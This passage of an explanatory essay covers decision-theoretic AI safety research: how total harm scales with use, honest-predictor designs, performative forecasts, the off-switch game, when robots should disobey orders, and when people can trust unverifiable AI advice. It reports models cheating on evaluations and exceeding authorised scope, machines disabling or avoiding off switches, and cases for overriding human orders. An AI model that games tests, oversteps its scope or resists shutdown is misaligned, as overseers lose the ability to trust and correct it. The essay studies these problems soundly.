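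The record for 2026 is also mixed. In June, METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Newer models evidently don't always behave well enough to release, even when their developer has worked on the problem for years. Alignment tests are meant to help developers decide which models to hold back, but if developers hold back the worst performers, the released models will look better than the full range of models they train. The case therefore also suggests some caution about trends across released models.

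### Why can total risk rise while the rate of bad behaviour falls?

A falling rate of bad behaviour is good news, but the total harm also depends on how much people use a model and on what each failure costs:

expected harm = number of tasks × rate of bad behaviour × average harm per case

In the invented example below, a new model misbehaves one-fifth as often as the old one.

| | Old model | New model |
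|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 1 million | 20 million |
| Rate of bad behaviour | 1% | 0.2% |
| Cases a month | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Average harm per case | $10 | $50 |
| Total harm a month | $100,000 | $2 million |
| Harm per task | 10 cents | 10 cents |

The total rises twentyfold. To keep it at $100,000, the developer would have to cut the rate to 0.01%. The average harm could rise because people give a better model longer tasks and more access to their accounts and systems. A more capable model is also more likely to succeed when it tries to bypass a security control. And people who have seen a model behave well may stop checking its work, so they catch fewer failures in time to prevent damage.

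Harm per task is the same for both models, so a customer with one task has no reason to prefer the old one, and the new one will probably do the task better. The total benefits may also have grown twentyfold or more. But the harm sometimes falls on people who aren't customers, and some harms are too large for any number of finished tasks to make up for. If both models fail catastrophically once in 20 million tasks, the old model would cause a catastrophe about every 20 months and the new one about every month.

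## Can people take the machine's predictions and supply the goals themselves?

One way to avoid these failures is to leave the decisions to people. The machine would predict what each action would cause, and people would score the outcomes and choose. In the formula for the best action, the machine would supply P and people would supply U. People could then benefit from the machine's better predictions without trusting its objective.

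The best-known version of this idea is oracle AI. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) defines an oracle as a system that only answers questions, so it can influence the world only through its users. It could still do harm by manipulating them.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The newest design of this kind is meant to remove any motive for manipulation. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a Predictor that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Developers usually train language models to imitate human writing and then to earn human approval. Bengio and colleagues suspect that both steps can give a model goals that nobody specified.

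Their design changes the training data and the reward. Software first relabels most of the text as a record of what somebody claimed. A post calling a vaccine dangerous becomes a record that a certain person wrote this on a certain date, and the Predictor must estimate how likely the claim is to be true. Training then rewards the Predictor only for explaining a fixed set of data, so it can't gain from anything that happens after people read its answers. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the design, holds that understanding of any depth can be separated from preferences about what happens in the world.

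Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. A dangerous one would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such patterns are rare among possible predictors and that nothing in training favours them. The proof doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes. They also specify what the relabelling software must do but don't give an algorithm for it.

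Even if someone builds such a Predictor and it works, people would still have to be able to supply the goals separately. Philosophers debated a similar division of labour in the 1950s, with a scientist in the machine's place.

### Rudner and Jeffrey

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argued that scientists can't leave values to other people. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

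Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of active virus. A doctor about to vaccinate a child needs to be surer of this than a vet about to vaccinate a pet monkey. No single verdict suits both, and the doctor's stricter standard would be wrong for the vet. Given the probability instead, each can decide based on what is at stake in their own case.

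Jeffrey also discusses a skater who is 80% sure that the ice on a lake is thick enough. If she stays at home when the ice would have held, that is a false alarm. If she skates when it is too thin, that is a miss. With p as the probability of thin ice, the expected costs are

staying at home: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

skating: p × cost of a miss

She should therefore stay at home whenever

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

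Jeffrey's skater dislikes a soaking exactly as much as she enjoys an afternoon's skating, so getting soaked and needlessly staying home each count as a loss of 1 for her. For someone who can't swim, getting soaked might count as a loss of 9.

| | False alarm | Miss | Stay at home if p is above | Choice when p is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's skater | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Skate (0.2 against 0.8) |
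| A skater who can't swim | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | Stay at home (0.8 against 1.8) |

Two skaters with different goals can correctly make opposite choices from the same forecast. If a machine reported only "safe" because thin ice was less likely than not, the skater who should stay off the lake would go out on it.

Jeffrey admitted that his view faced practical difficulties and didn't resemble ordinary science. Physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws, without probabilities. A machine could overcome some of these difficulties, since it can attach a probability to every statement it makes and revise those probabilities on request.

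Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so has made a value judgement. Jeffrey denied that scientists need to accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest to his view.

The objection applies to machines in practice, because a machine has to decide when to stop gathering evidence and report. Suppose more measurements could put the chance of thin ice anywhere from 5% to 35%. Jeffrey's skater will skate whatever the result, so the machine can stop measuring for her, but another measurement could change the decision of the skater who can't swim. The machine can't tell whether the measurement is worth making unless it knows how bad each mistake would be for the user. This is manageable when a user can specify that in advance.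 It is harder when the machine advises a government, because mistakes affect many people, who disagree about how bad they would be. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for this kind of adviser, partly by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions.

### Who decides what the machine reports?

The skater has only two options and one danger to consider. Most plans involve many more of both, so somebody has to choose which ones the machine examines and reports. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the same design, recalls King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then turned his food and his daughter to gold. A question-answering system could have warned him, but only if he had asked about his daughter or it had some way to tell that she mattered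 more to him than the other things he would touch.

Suppose a town asks a machine about the side effects of a proposed dam. The numbers below are invented.

| Side effect | Probability | How bad the residents would consider it | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust during construction | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Fewer fish downstream | 30% | 10 | 3 |
| The dam bursts | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |

If the machine reports only the two most likely effects, it leaves out the burst, which accounts for more than 70% of the expected harm. To report the most important effects, it needs information about how bad the residents would consider each one. An evaluation can also leave out important effects. For example, the bail study had no way to score outcomes such as keeping a carer with his children.

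Reporting everything would not solve the problem. Twenty side effects that may or may not occur can combine in more than a million ways, and nobody could score them all. The residents could score each effect separately and add up the scores, which takes only 20 judgements, but the total will be wrong when effects interact. For example, losing one of two roads to a hospital is an inconvenience, but losing both could kill people.

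The machine could also predict which effects the residents would object to if they understood them. The town could test this prediction by asking some of the residents. But the machine would then be estimating U as well as P, and a mistake in its estimate of U would work like a flaw in a proxy objective. People could correct it only if they noticed that something was missing.

Bengio and colleagues put their system's value judgement outside the Predictor. A separate layer withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of harm) by more than a set threshold. Someone has to decide what counts as harm and where to set the threshold. Jeffrey's division can therefore hold inside the Predictor even though Rudner's argument applies to the layer around it.

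Even the form of the rule involves a judgement about values. An answer that raises the chance of a disaster from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by 0.70, and one that raises it from one in a million to two in a million increases them by 0.69. A threshold of 0.5 would block both answers, although the first adds 10,000 times as much risk. The rule also leaves out how useful an answer would be. This caution may be sensible for a very powerful system, but some users would reasonably reject it.

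The people who supply the goals may also be opponents. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) imagine a defender and an attacker searching for treasure that is equally likely to be in either of two places. If only one of them picks the right place, that person gets all of it. Otherwise they get half each. Without advice, each gets half on average. If a machine tells only the defender where the treasure is, she gets three quarters on average, because the attacker guesses wrong half the time. If it tells both, each gets half again. Mattsson and colleagues also prove that, in a broad class of games where one side's gain is the other's loss, public advice that always lets the defender find her best strategy also lets an equally capable attacker find his. In most real conflicts, as they acknowledge, one side's gain is not entirely the other's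 loss, but whoever publishes a prediction still affects who wins.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Jeffrey could assume that nothing the scientist said about the ice would change its thickness. Many social predictions, however, influence the outcomes they are about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges him a high interest rate, which makes him more likely to default.

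Another of their examples, adapted here with invented numbers, shows how this affects accuracy. Suppose the default rate in a group of borrowers is 60% plus one fifth of the bank's forecast. If the bank forecasts 60%, then 72% default. If it updates its forecast to 72%, then 74.4% default, and with further updates the forecast and the default rate both approach 75%. Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast like the 75% one performatively stable, because the data it produces give the bank no reason to change it. They prove that repeated updating converges to a stable forecast if, among other conditions, outcomes don't respond too strongly to the forecast.

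A forecast higher than the stable one can have a smaller error. At the stable forecast of 75%, the average Brier score is 0.1875. If the bank forecasts 83.3%, about 76.7% of the borrowers default, and the score falls to 0.1833. This forecast is too high, but it pushes more borrowers into default, and more one-sided outcomes are easier to predict. A machine optimised only for its accuracy score would therefore have an incentive to harm these borrowers.

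*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes a way to remove this incentive. After someone submits a question, a biased coin determines whether anyone reads the answer. The system earns a reward only if nobody reads the answer and it was right, so it never benefits from influencing anyone. Bengio and colleagues aim for a similar result by training on fixed data. However, a system that learned to predict what happens when nobody reads its answer may make forecasts that become false once people read them.

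In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025). In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence events and still match them on average. Perdomo shows that a program can find such forecasts efficiently, even when outcomes jump in response to a forecast.

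He also shows that they can be useless. In his example, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely if it is higher. A forecaster who picks at random between 50% and a figure just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score is 0.25, the same as for someone who always answers 50%. She would get a much better score, 0.01, by forecasting either 0%, which makes the true chance 1%, or 100%, which makes it 99%.

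Now suppose the event is the failure of a bank whose customers will panic if they expect it to fail. One of the two best forecasts saves the bank and the other ruins it. They are equally accurate, so the forecaster must choose between them for some other reason, which will depend on what she wants to happen.

A defender of the division has a good reply for private decisions, since the machine can forecast the outcome of each option separately. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that people sometimes make a prediction in order to change the outcome, as when a doctor estimates a patient's risk of a disease so that they can prevent it. The machine can tell the doctor that the risk is, say, 30% without treatment and 10% with it. Reading these forecasts may change what the doctor does, but it needn't change what would happen under either option.

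A public announcement is itself one of the options to choose from. A bank regulator could privately ask the machine what would follow from each possible statement and then choose one. People still make the decision, but only those who see the private forecasts. Everyone else receives a statement that the regulator chose for its effects.

### Which judgements can people divide with a machine?

This division of labour works best when a user knows her options, can score their consequences, and is the only person whose behaviour the forecast will change. The skater, the doctor and the vet are all in this position, provided the machine's forecasts are causal. For a plan as complicated as building a dam, the machine can still do most of the predicting, but people have to supply some of their values before it starts, because it needs them to decide which effects to look for, how long to investigate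 them and which to report. Where a forecast will change how the public behaves, nobody can decide what to publish on accuracy alone.

The division also fails when decisions come too quickly for people to score each one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that someone could turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and having other software carry out the answers. Bengio told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in April 2026 that the honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter. Even if Bengio is right, the user would supply the goal only once, at the start. The layer around the Predictor could block steps it identified as harmful, but the agent would still choose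 among the remaining steps according to whatever goal the user had written down.

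## When should a machine act against a human instruction?

People can still correct a machine that is carrying out a plan by itself, by giving it a new instruction or switching it off. A system that treats its objective as settled may resist, like the one in the earlier example that did best by disabling its switch. For a machine that is unsure what its principal wants, an order to stop may be evidence that its plan is bad. Whether that machine should obey depends on how often it and the person are each mistaken, and on how accurately it estimates both error rates.

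### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a simple model. A robot is considering one action, which may be good or bad for a person. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for her, but she can't write her preferences down in full, so it has only probabilities for the action's value. It has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass her.
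- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, and she then either allows it or switches the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If she can always tell a good action from a bad one, waiting yields 6, because she allows the good action and blocks the bad one. If she makes the wrong choice at a rate e, waiting yields

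0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 when e is below 0.4, so the robot should wait even for someone who is wrong more than a third of the time.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting | Waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting for a judge who errs 20% of the time | Waiting is best if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 | 0.1 |
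| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 | Never |

In each row, the limit on e is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. So when the stakes are equal, whoever is wrong less often should decide, but unequal stakes change this rule. If a bad action lost 100 instead of 10, a robot that was 95% sure its action was good would gain 4.5 on average by acting, but it should still wait for anyone who is wrong less than about 34% of the time.

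Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfect judge is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is Good's theorem again, with the person's decision as the free observation. But her decision has to depend on the action's value. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would yield only half of the 2 expected from acting.

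A robot that is certain of its objective has nothing to learn from a person, so it does worse by waiting for her decision whenever she might be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different model, that a robot dealing with imperfectly rational people will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

A robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler can barely judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

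For adults, they assume that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. By their formula, someone who errs 20% of the time about an action worth 10 or −10 would err 47% of the time if it were worth 1 or −1, and about once in a million times if it were worth 100 or −100. This seems to underestimate how often people make grave mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the assumption typically unrealistic, and works out what the robot should do for any pattern of human error.

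### What if the machine is overconfident?

The robot in the example chooses by its own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose it puts the chance that the action is good at 90%, when the true figure is still 60%. With a judge who errs 20% of the time, it calculates an expected value of 8 for acting and 7 for waiting, so it acts. The true expected values are 2 for acting and 4 for waiting, so its overconfidence leaves the person worse off by 2 on average.

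If the confidence had been justified, acting would have gained her 1. Bypassing this judge is therefore worthwhile only if there is less than a one-in-three chance that the robot's 90% should have been 60%. The robot's confidence in this one action isn't enough to establish that the chance is that low. A record of how often such actions turned out well when the robot was 90% sure would be more useful, particularly if someone else had kept it.

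Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In their simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot a noisy reading of the person's preferences and varied how uncertain it remained afterwards. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one ineffective.

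### When does disobedience help?

The off-switch game has one action and one decision. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives a series of orders from a person and decides each time whether to obey. The person knows her own preferences but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot starts without knowing her preferences and learns about them from her orders.

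Suppose the traveller always prefers the same road but names the wrong one 20% of the time, and her route program initially treats both roads as equally likely to be her preference. She orders the motorway four times and then the back roads once. Each order is four times as likely if she prefers the road she named, so the odds that she prefers the motorway are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or 64 to 1. The program should take the motorway, against her latest order. A program that always obeyed her would take the wrong road on one trip in five.

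Milli and colleagues define a robot's autonomy advantage as the average extra value it produces compared with following every order. They prove that this advantage is never negative for the best possible robot with a correct model of the person giving the orders. That robot can't expect to lose by also considering her earlier orders, because it can still follow the current one if that looks best. It obeys every order only if she never makes a mistake. Any robot must sometimes disobey to have a positive advantage.

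They also simulated a robot that had ten possible actions in each round, each described by ten numbers, or features. The person's preferences were a set of weights on those features, and she was more likely to order an action the more it was worth to her. The robot looked for the weights that made her past orders most probable, then chose the best action by those weights. Its advantage was positive and rose towards the maximum possible, while its obedience fell until it followed her only when her order was the best one available. When the simulated person made more mistakes, the robot took longer to learn what she wanted, but its eventual advantage was larger.

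### When the machine leaves out something people care about

These results assume that the robot knows which features matter. Milli and colleagues also tested robots with too many features or too few. A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than it should have been, but still gained from its autonomy. A robot with missing features disobeyed too often, and could leave the person worse off than a robot that did as it was told.

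The traveller's flights are a feature of this kind. By her own score, the motorway is four minutes better than the back roads on ordinary trips, but 46 minutes worse when she has a flight to catch. Suppose 5% of her trips are to catch a flight, and she still names the wrong road 20% of the time. The table compares a program that always obeys her with two that overrule her.

| What the program knows | Minutes gained on 95 ordinary trips | Minutes gained on 5 trips to catch a flight | Total |
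|---|---|---|---|
| Driving times and her flights | 76 | 46 | 122 |
| Driving times only | 76 | −184 | −108 |

Both programs save her four minutes on each of the 19 ordinary trips when she names the back roads by mistake. But the program that knows only driving times also overrules her on the four trips when she correctly orders the back roads to catch a plane, and she loses 46 minutes each time. Although that program is right in 19 of the 23 cases where it disobeys her, it loses her more time overall than it saves.

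The program would also have trouble detecting its mistake. It treats every order to take the back roads as a slip, so it predicts about 20 such orders in a hundred trips. It receives 23, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot starts by obeying a fixed number of orders. For each one, it infers preferences from that order alone and checks whether those preferences would have led it to the same action. If its list of features is complete, the check should nearly always succeed, because almost any order fits some set of preferences. If the check often fails, the robot probably lacks a feature and should go on obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, a robot that used this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

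Whether the test works depends on the choices the person faces. Suppose there were three roads, averaging 36, 40 and 50 minutes. Someone who cared only about driving time would order the fastest road if she disliked driving and the slowest if she enjoyed it, but never the middle one. An order for the 40-minute road would show that she cared about something else. With only two roads, the program can interpret an order for the slower one as a fondness for driving, so it passes the test and keeps making her miss flights.

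Milli and colleagues conclude that developers should eventually build robots that decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now robots should err on the side of obedience. Developers can do this by giving robots more features than they seem to need, or by choosing a learning method that tolerates mistakes. The robot in their simulations takes the same actions even if it misjudges how error-prone the person is, whereas the theoretically best robot may not.

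### Carey's objection

The AI researcher Ryan Carey went further and questioned whether uncertainty about preferences makes a machine safe to switch off at all. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers machines that learn what a person wants from her behaviour and try to provide it, an arrangement formally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In his example, a risky course of action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and a safe one is worth 1. The person knows the risky course's value, but the machine doesn't.

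There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus. The machine then assigns the risky course a value of either 2 or 54. Both are better than the safe course and better than shutting down, so no order can change its decision. If the human tells it to stop, it can only treat the order as a mistake. In 5% of all cases, the typing error coincides with the bad value and she loses 50. That is an expected loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 she could gain at best, so she would do better not to use the machine.

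This machine is uncertain about her preferences, as the off-switch game recommends, but the truth isn't among the possibilities it considers. The medical program that had never heard of the harmless infection had the same problem. Carey shows that the test for missing features can fail for a similar reason. Suppose a machine has only one label for a good action and a bad one, so it can't tell them apart. It watches a person repeatedly choose the good one, predicts her choice perfectly and passes the test, and then performs the bad one forever.

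Requiring the machine to stop when told, whatever it believes, works in Carey's example. The person can order the safe course, then order a shutdown if a faulty machine takes the risky one, which gives her 0.9 on average. But the loss returns if the machine can find a route on which the shutdown switch doesn't work. Engineers could reward it for shutting down, but then it would shut itself down when nothing was wrong. They could instead compensate it for exactly what it would lose by stopping, but then it would avoid the switch for even a trivial benefit.

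Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when much of the other software is wrong. The machine must also have no incentive to remove the module. He thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't describe one.

His example is contrived, and testing might catch a sign error this drastic. Still, people need an off switch most when something they relied on has failed, and the theorem about deference assumes that the machine's model of their preferences hasn't failed. The theorem is a reason to build machines that are uncertain about their objectives, but a machine that met its conditions on paper would still need a working off switch.

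Later critics have added to the list of assumptions. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that a machine may not value learning, and that one that does may still not be certain of learning our actual preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that deference weakens if the machine is overconfident or the human irrational. It also describes a suggestion by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that developers instead train a system to defer, by rewarding deference and penalising it for avoiding shutdown. The machine then doesn't need to infer from its own uncertainty that it should obey, but developers have to find out whether it still defers in situations that training didn't cover.

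### What if the machine knows something the person doesn't?

In the original off-switch game, the person knows her own preferences and everything the robot knows. A machine with better sensors will often know things that she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side private information and shows that the machine should sometimes act without asking, even if it shares the person's objective and she is perfectly rational.

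In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has code that works on only one version, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Her computer | Legacy code, written for 1.0 | Modern code, written for 2.0 |
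|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its request. She should refuse on version 1.0, because 3 and −5 average −1, and agree on version 2.0, because −1 and 5 average 2. This gives an average of 1 over all four cases.

The best arrangement is for the machine to run legacy code without asking and to ask about modern code. This gives an average of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The machine sometimes runs code that she would have blocked, but the worst result is a harmless failure, and it still consults her when her computer might crash. If she could tell the machine which version she has, they would average 2.

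Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make every decision. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information may make the machine defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the machine should always ask if the person can see only the first digit. If she can see the whole number, the machine should run one kind of code without asking and ask only about the other kind, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. When the machine asks, she knows which kind of code it has, and seeing the whole number lets her make better use of that knowledge.

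This complicates an earlier result by Carey and Tom Everitt. In *Human Control* (2023), they prove that a machine that learns people's preferences will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. One condition is that the machine knows what the person has observed, and the file-deleting machine doesn't know which version she has seen.

A payoff of 1.75 is better than 1 only if the payoffs include everything she cares about, and Garber and colleagues point out that they may not. She might, for instance, object to a machine running code on her computer without permission even if the code does no damage. Garber and colleagues also leave open how often cases like their examples arise in practice.

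### A warning that nobody heeds

In the file example, the person understands what it means when the machine asks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) examines a case where the person doesn't understand this. A warehouse robot is about to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and the load will probably fall, but the operator can't see this. She values a safe grab at 430 on average and a hazardous one at −840. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and is willing to let it proceed.

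The robot can ask her to review the action, at a cost of 100. If she treats the request as routine, she will still put the chance of a hazard at 30% and approve. The robot gains nothing by asking, so it doesn't ask, and the load falls. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, its request raises her estimate to 100% and she stops the grab. The robot gives only a 50% chance that its operator would want to stop a hazardous grab, but the shared understanding is still worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average.

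Tong expects the same problem with a coding agent that has found a bug its non-technical boss can't see. People may learn from accidents to take requests more seriously, but only after the accidents have done harm. Requests are more credible if they are rare, so a machine that asked about everything out of caution would teach people to approve without looking.

Tong's robot can only act or ask. The robot in the off-switch game could also switch itself off, which here would prevent the accident without the operator's help. Refusing to start is less dangerous than carrying on after an order to stop. If the robot refuses because it is wrong about the bracket, the delivery takes longer and the operator can send someone to look at the shelf, but if it wrongly ignores an order to stop, she may be unable to prevent the damage. A machine should therefore need much stronger grounds for overriding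 a stop order than for declining to start.

Stopping can be dangerous, however. A car that obeyed a passenger's instruction to cut its engine in the fast lane could kill everyone inside. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, because different behaviour may be desirable in each.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models include no penalty for using human attention. In the first example, waiting for a judge who errs 20% of the time is worth 2 more than acting, so a penalty of more than 2 for delay or interruption would make acting the better choice. According to Garber and colleagues, Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results of the off-switch game depend on feedback carrying no such penalty.

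The person is also the robot's only source of information about her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. A machine that could predict her reaction from thousands of her old messages might have little reason to ask her. It would then rely entirely on a model of her that might leave something out.

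Several extensions cover more than one decision or more than one machine. *The Oversight Game* (2025) lets a machine choose repeatedly between acting and asking as its situation changes, and contains the off-switch game as a special case. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds two dangers that a model of a single decision leaves out. A machine might gradually weaken people's control, or create other agents that don't accept correction. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the off-switch game to two interacting agents. The basic versions still assume that everyone knows the rules of the game and that the machine chooses by expected value, which is at best an approximation for systems built on language models.

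The off-switch game leaves out the interests of everyone except the person who holds the switch, which is perhaps its largest omission. If she ordered the machine to defraud a neighbour and was right that this would make her richer, a machine built on this model would have no reason to refuse. Its designers could include the neighbour's interests in the objective, but then the switch-holder's orders would no longer be reliable evidence of what the machine should do, and someone would have to decide how much weight each person's interests deserve.

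## When should people rely on a judgement they cannot check?

A machine that waits for a person's decision treats her judgement as evidence about what it should do. People face the reverse problem when a machine gives them advice they cannot evaluate. Bostrom argued that we should generally defer to a superintelligence because its beliefs are more likely than ours to be true. But people first have to establish that a particular machine is better than they are on the question at hand, and that depends on how they would find out if it were wrong.

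### Cheap and costly checks

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Few people could quickly name two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives a more general case, in which a machine has to determine whether some combination of true-or-false choices meets a list of conditions. If the answer is yes, the machine can prove it by producing the choices. Much of mathematics can also be checked this way, using formal proofs. A small program verifies every step, so the reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, but she does have to make sure that the formal statement is the one she wanted proved.

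Judgements about means are harder to check in full, because they compare an action with its alternatives. A route program can show a traveller a way to the airport that takes 40 minutes, but this doesn't prove that there is no faster one. If 40 minutes is fast enough for her, she only needs to check that the route takes no longer than that, not that it is the fastest.

As AI systems take on broader tasks, it becomes harder to write automatic checks that cover everything that matters, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) argues that even an expert would struggle to judge the full output of an autonomous agent directly. People can instead wait to see how the machine's decisions turn out, but this can require many decisions. Suppose a machine makes the right choice 80% of the time and human engineers 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level,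 someone would need the results of nearly 300 decisions by each. A bank that makes hundreds of loans a week could collect that many results, but a town that builds one dam could not, and it may wait decades to learn whether building it was a good idea.

Checks can also go wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If the first rate is 10% and the second is 5%, a false claim gets through at most 15% of the time. Three independent checks would reduce that limit to about 0.3%, but three checks by someone who has misunderstood the claim are not independent.

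### What can a track record show?

Someone who can't check a judgement can look at how the system's earlier judgements turned out. Suppose a medical program was right in 950 of 1,000 cases. If future cases come from the same mix, its true success rate is probably between 94% and 96%.

The mix of cases may change, though, and a good record can cause the change. Suppose 900 of the cases were easy and the program got 99% of them right, while 100 were hard and it got 59% of those right. If this record leads doctors to handle the easy cases themselves and save the program for the hard ones, it will be right 59% of the time when they use it.

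Higher stakes create a different problem. A record of 50 mistakes about minor ailments doesn't show how well the program does when a mistake could kill, and if those cases are rare, the record may not include any.

A change in incentives can make a track record misleading even when the tasks look alike. A borrower who has repaid ten loans of $100 may be honest, or she may be hoping for a loan of $10,000 that she doesn't intend to repay. In a milder example, OpenAI's o3 cheated far more often on tasks where it could see how the scoring worked, so its good record on other tasks would have been a poor guide to its behavior on these.

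A track record is most useful when it covers recent cases of the same kind, when someone has scored it against the user's goal, and when the system has no more to gain from giving bad advice now than it did when the record was made.

### Should a machine's verdict replace our own reasons?

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) takes an older philosophical debate about deference to human experts and applies it to AI. An epistemic authority is, roughly, someone who is much better placed than you to know about a subject, who is able and willing to help you with it, and whom you recognise as such. A patient's doctor is a typical example. Lange thinks some AI systems could also qualify if an authority only needs to be better placed and reliable, and does not need beliefs or an intention to communicate.

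Preemptionism is the view that an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons, not just be added to them. Its defenders, including Linda Zagzebski, appeal to track records. They argue that if the authority is right more often than you are, any compromise between its judgement and yours risks making you less accurate.

In an invented example, a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not. A machine diagnoses such cases correctly 90% of the time and a doctor 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

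| | Chance that the machine is right |
|---|---|
| The doctor agrees with it | 95% |
| The doctor disagrees with it | 79% |

When the doctor and the machine disagree, the machine is probably right, so she should believe its diagnosis over her own. But her opinion should still affect how confident she is. If she ignores it, she will be 90% confident in every case, whether or not she agrees with the machine. Suppose a treatment is worth giving only when the chance of disease is above 85%. She should then treat patients whom they both consider ill, and order another test when only the machine considers the patient ill.

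How much a machine's agreement should reassure a person depends on how independent their mistakes are. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgements may be correlated because both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. So a doctor who learned from the same textbooks as the machine should be less reassured when it agrees with her.

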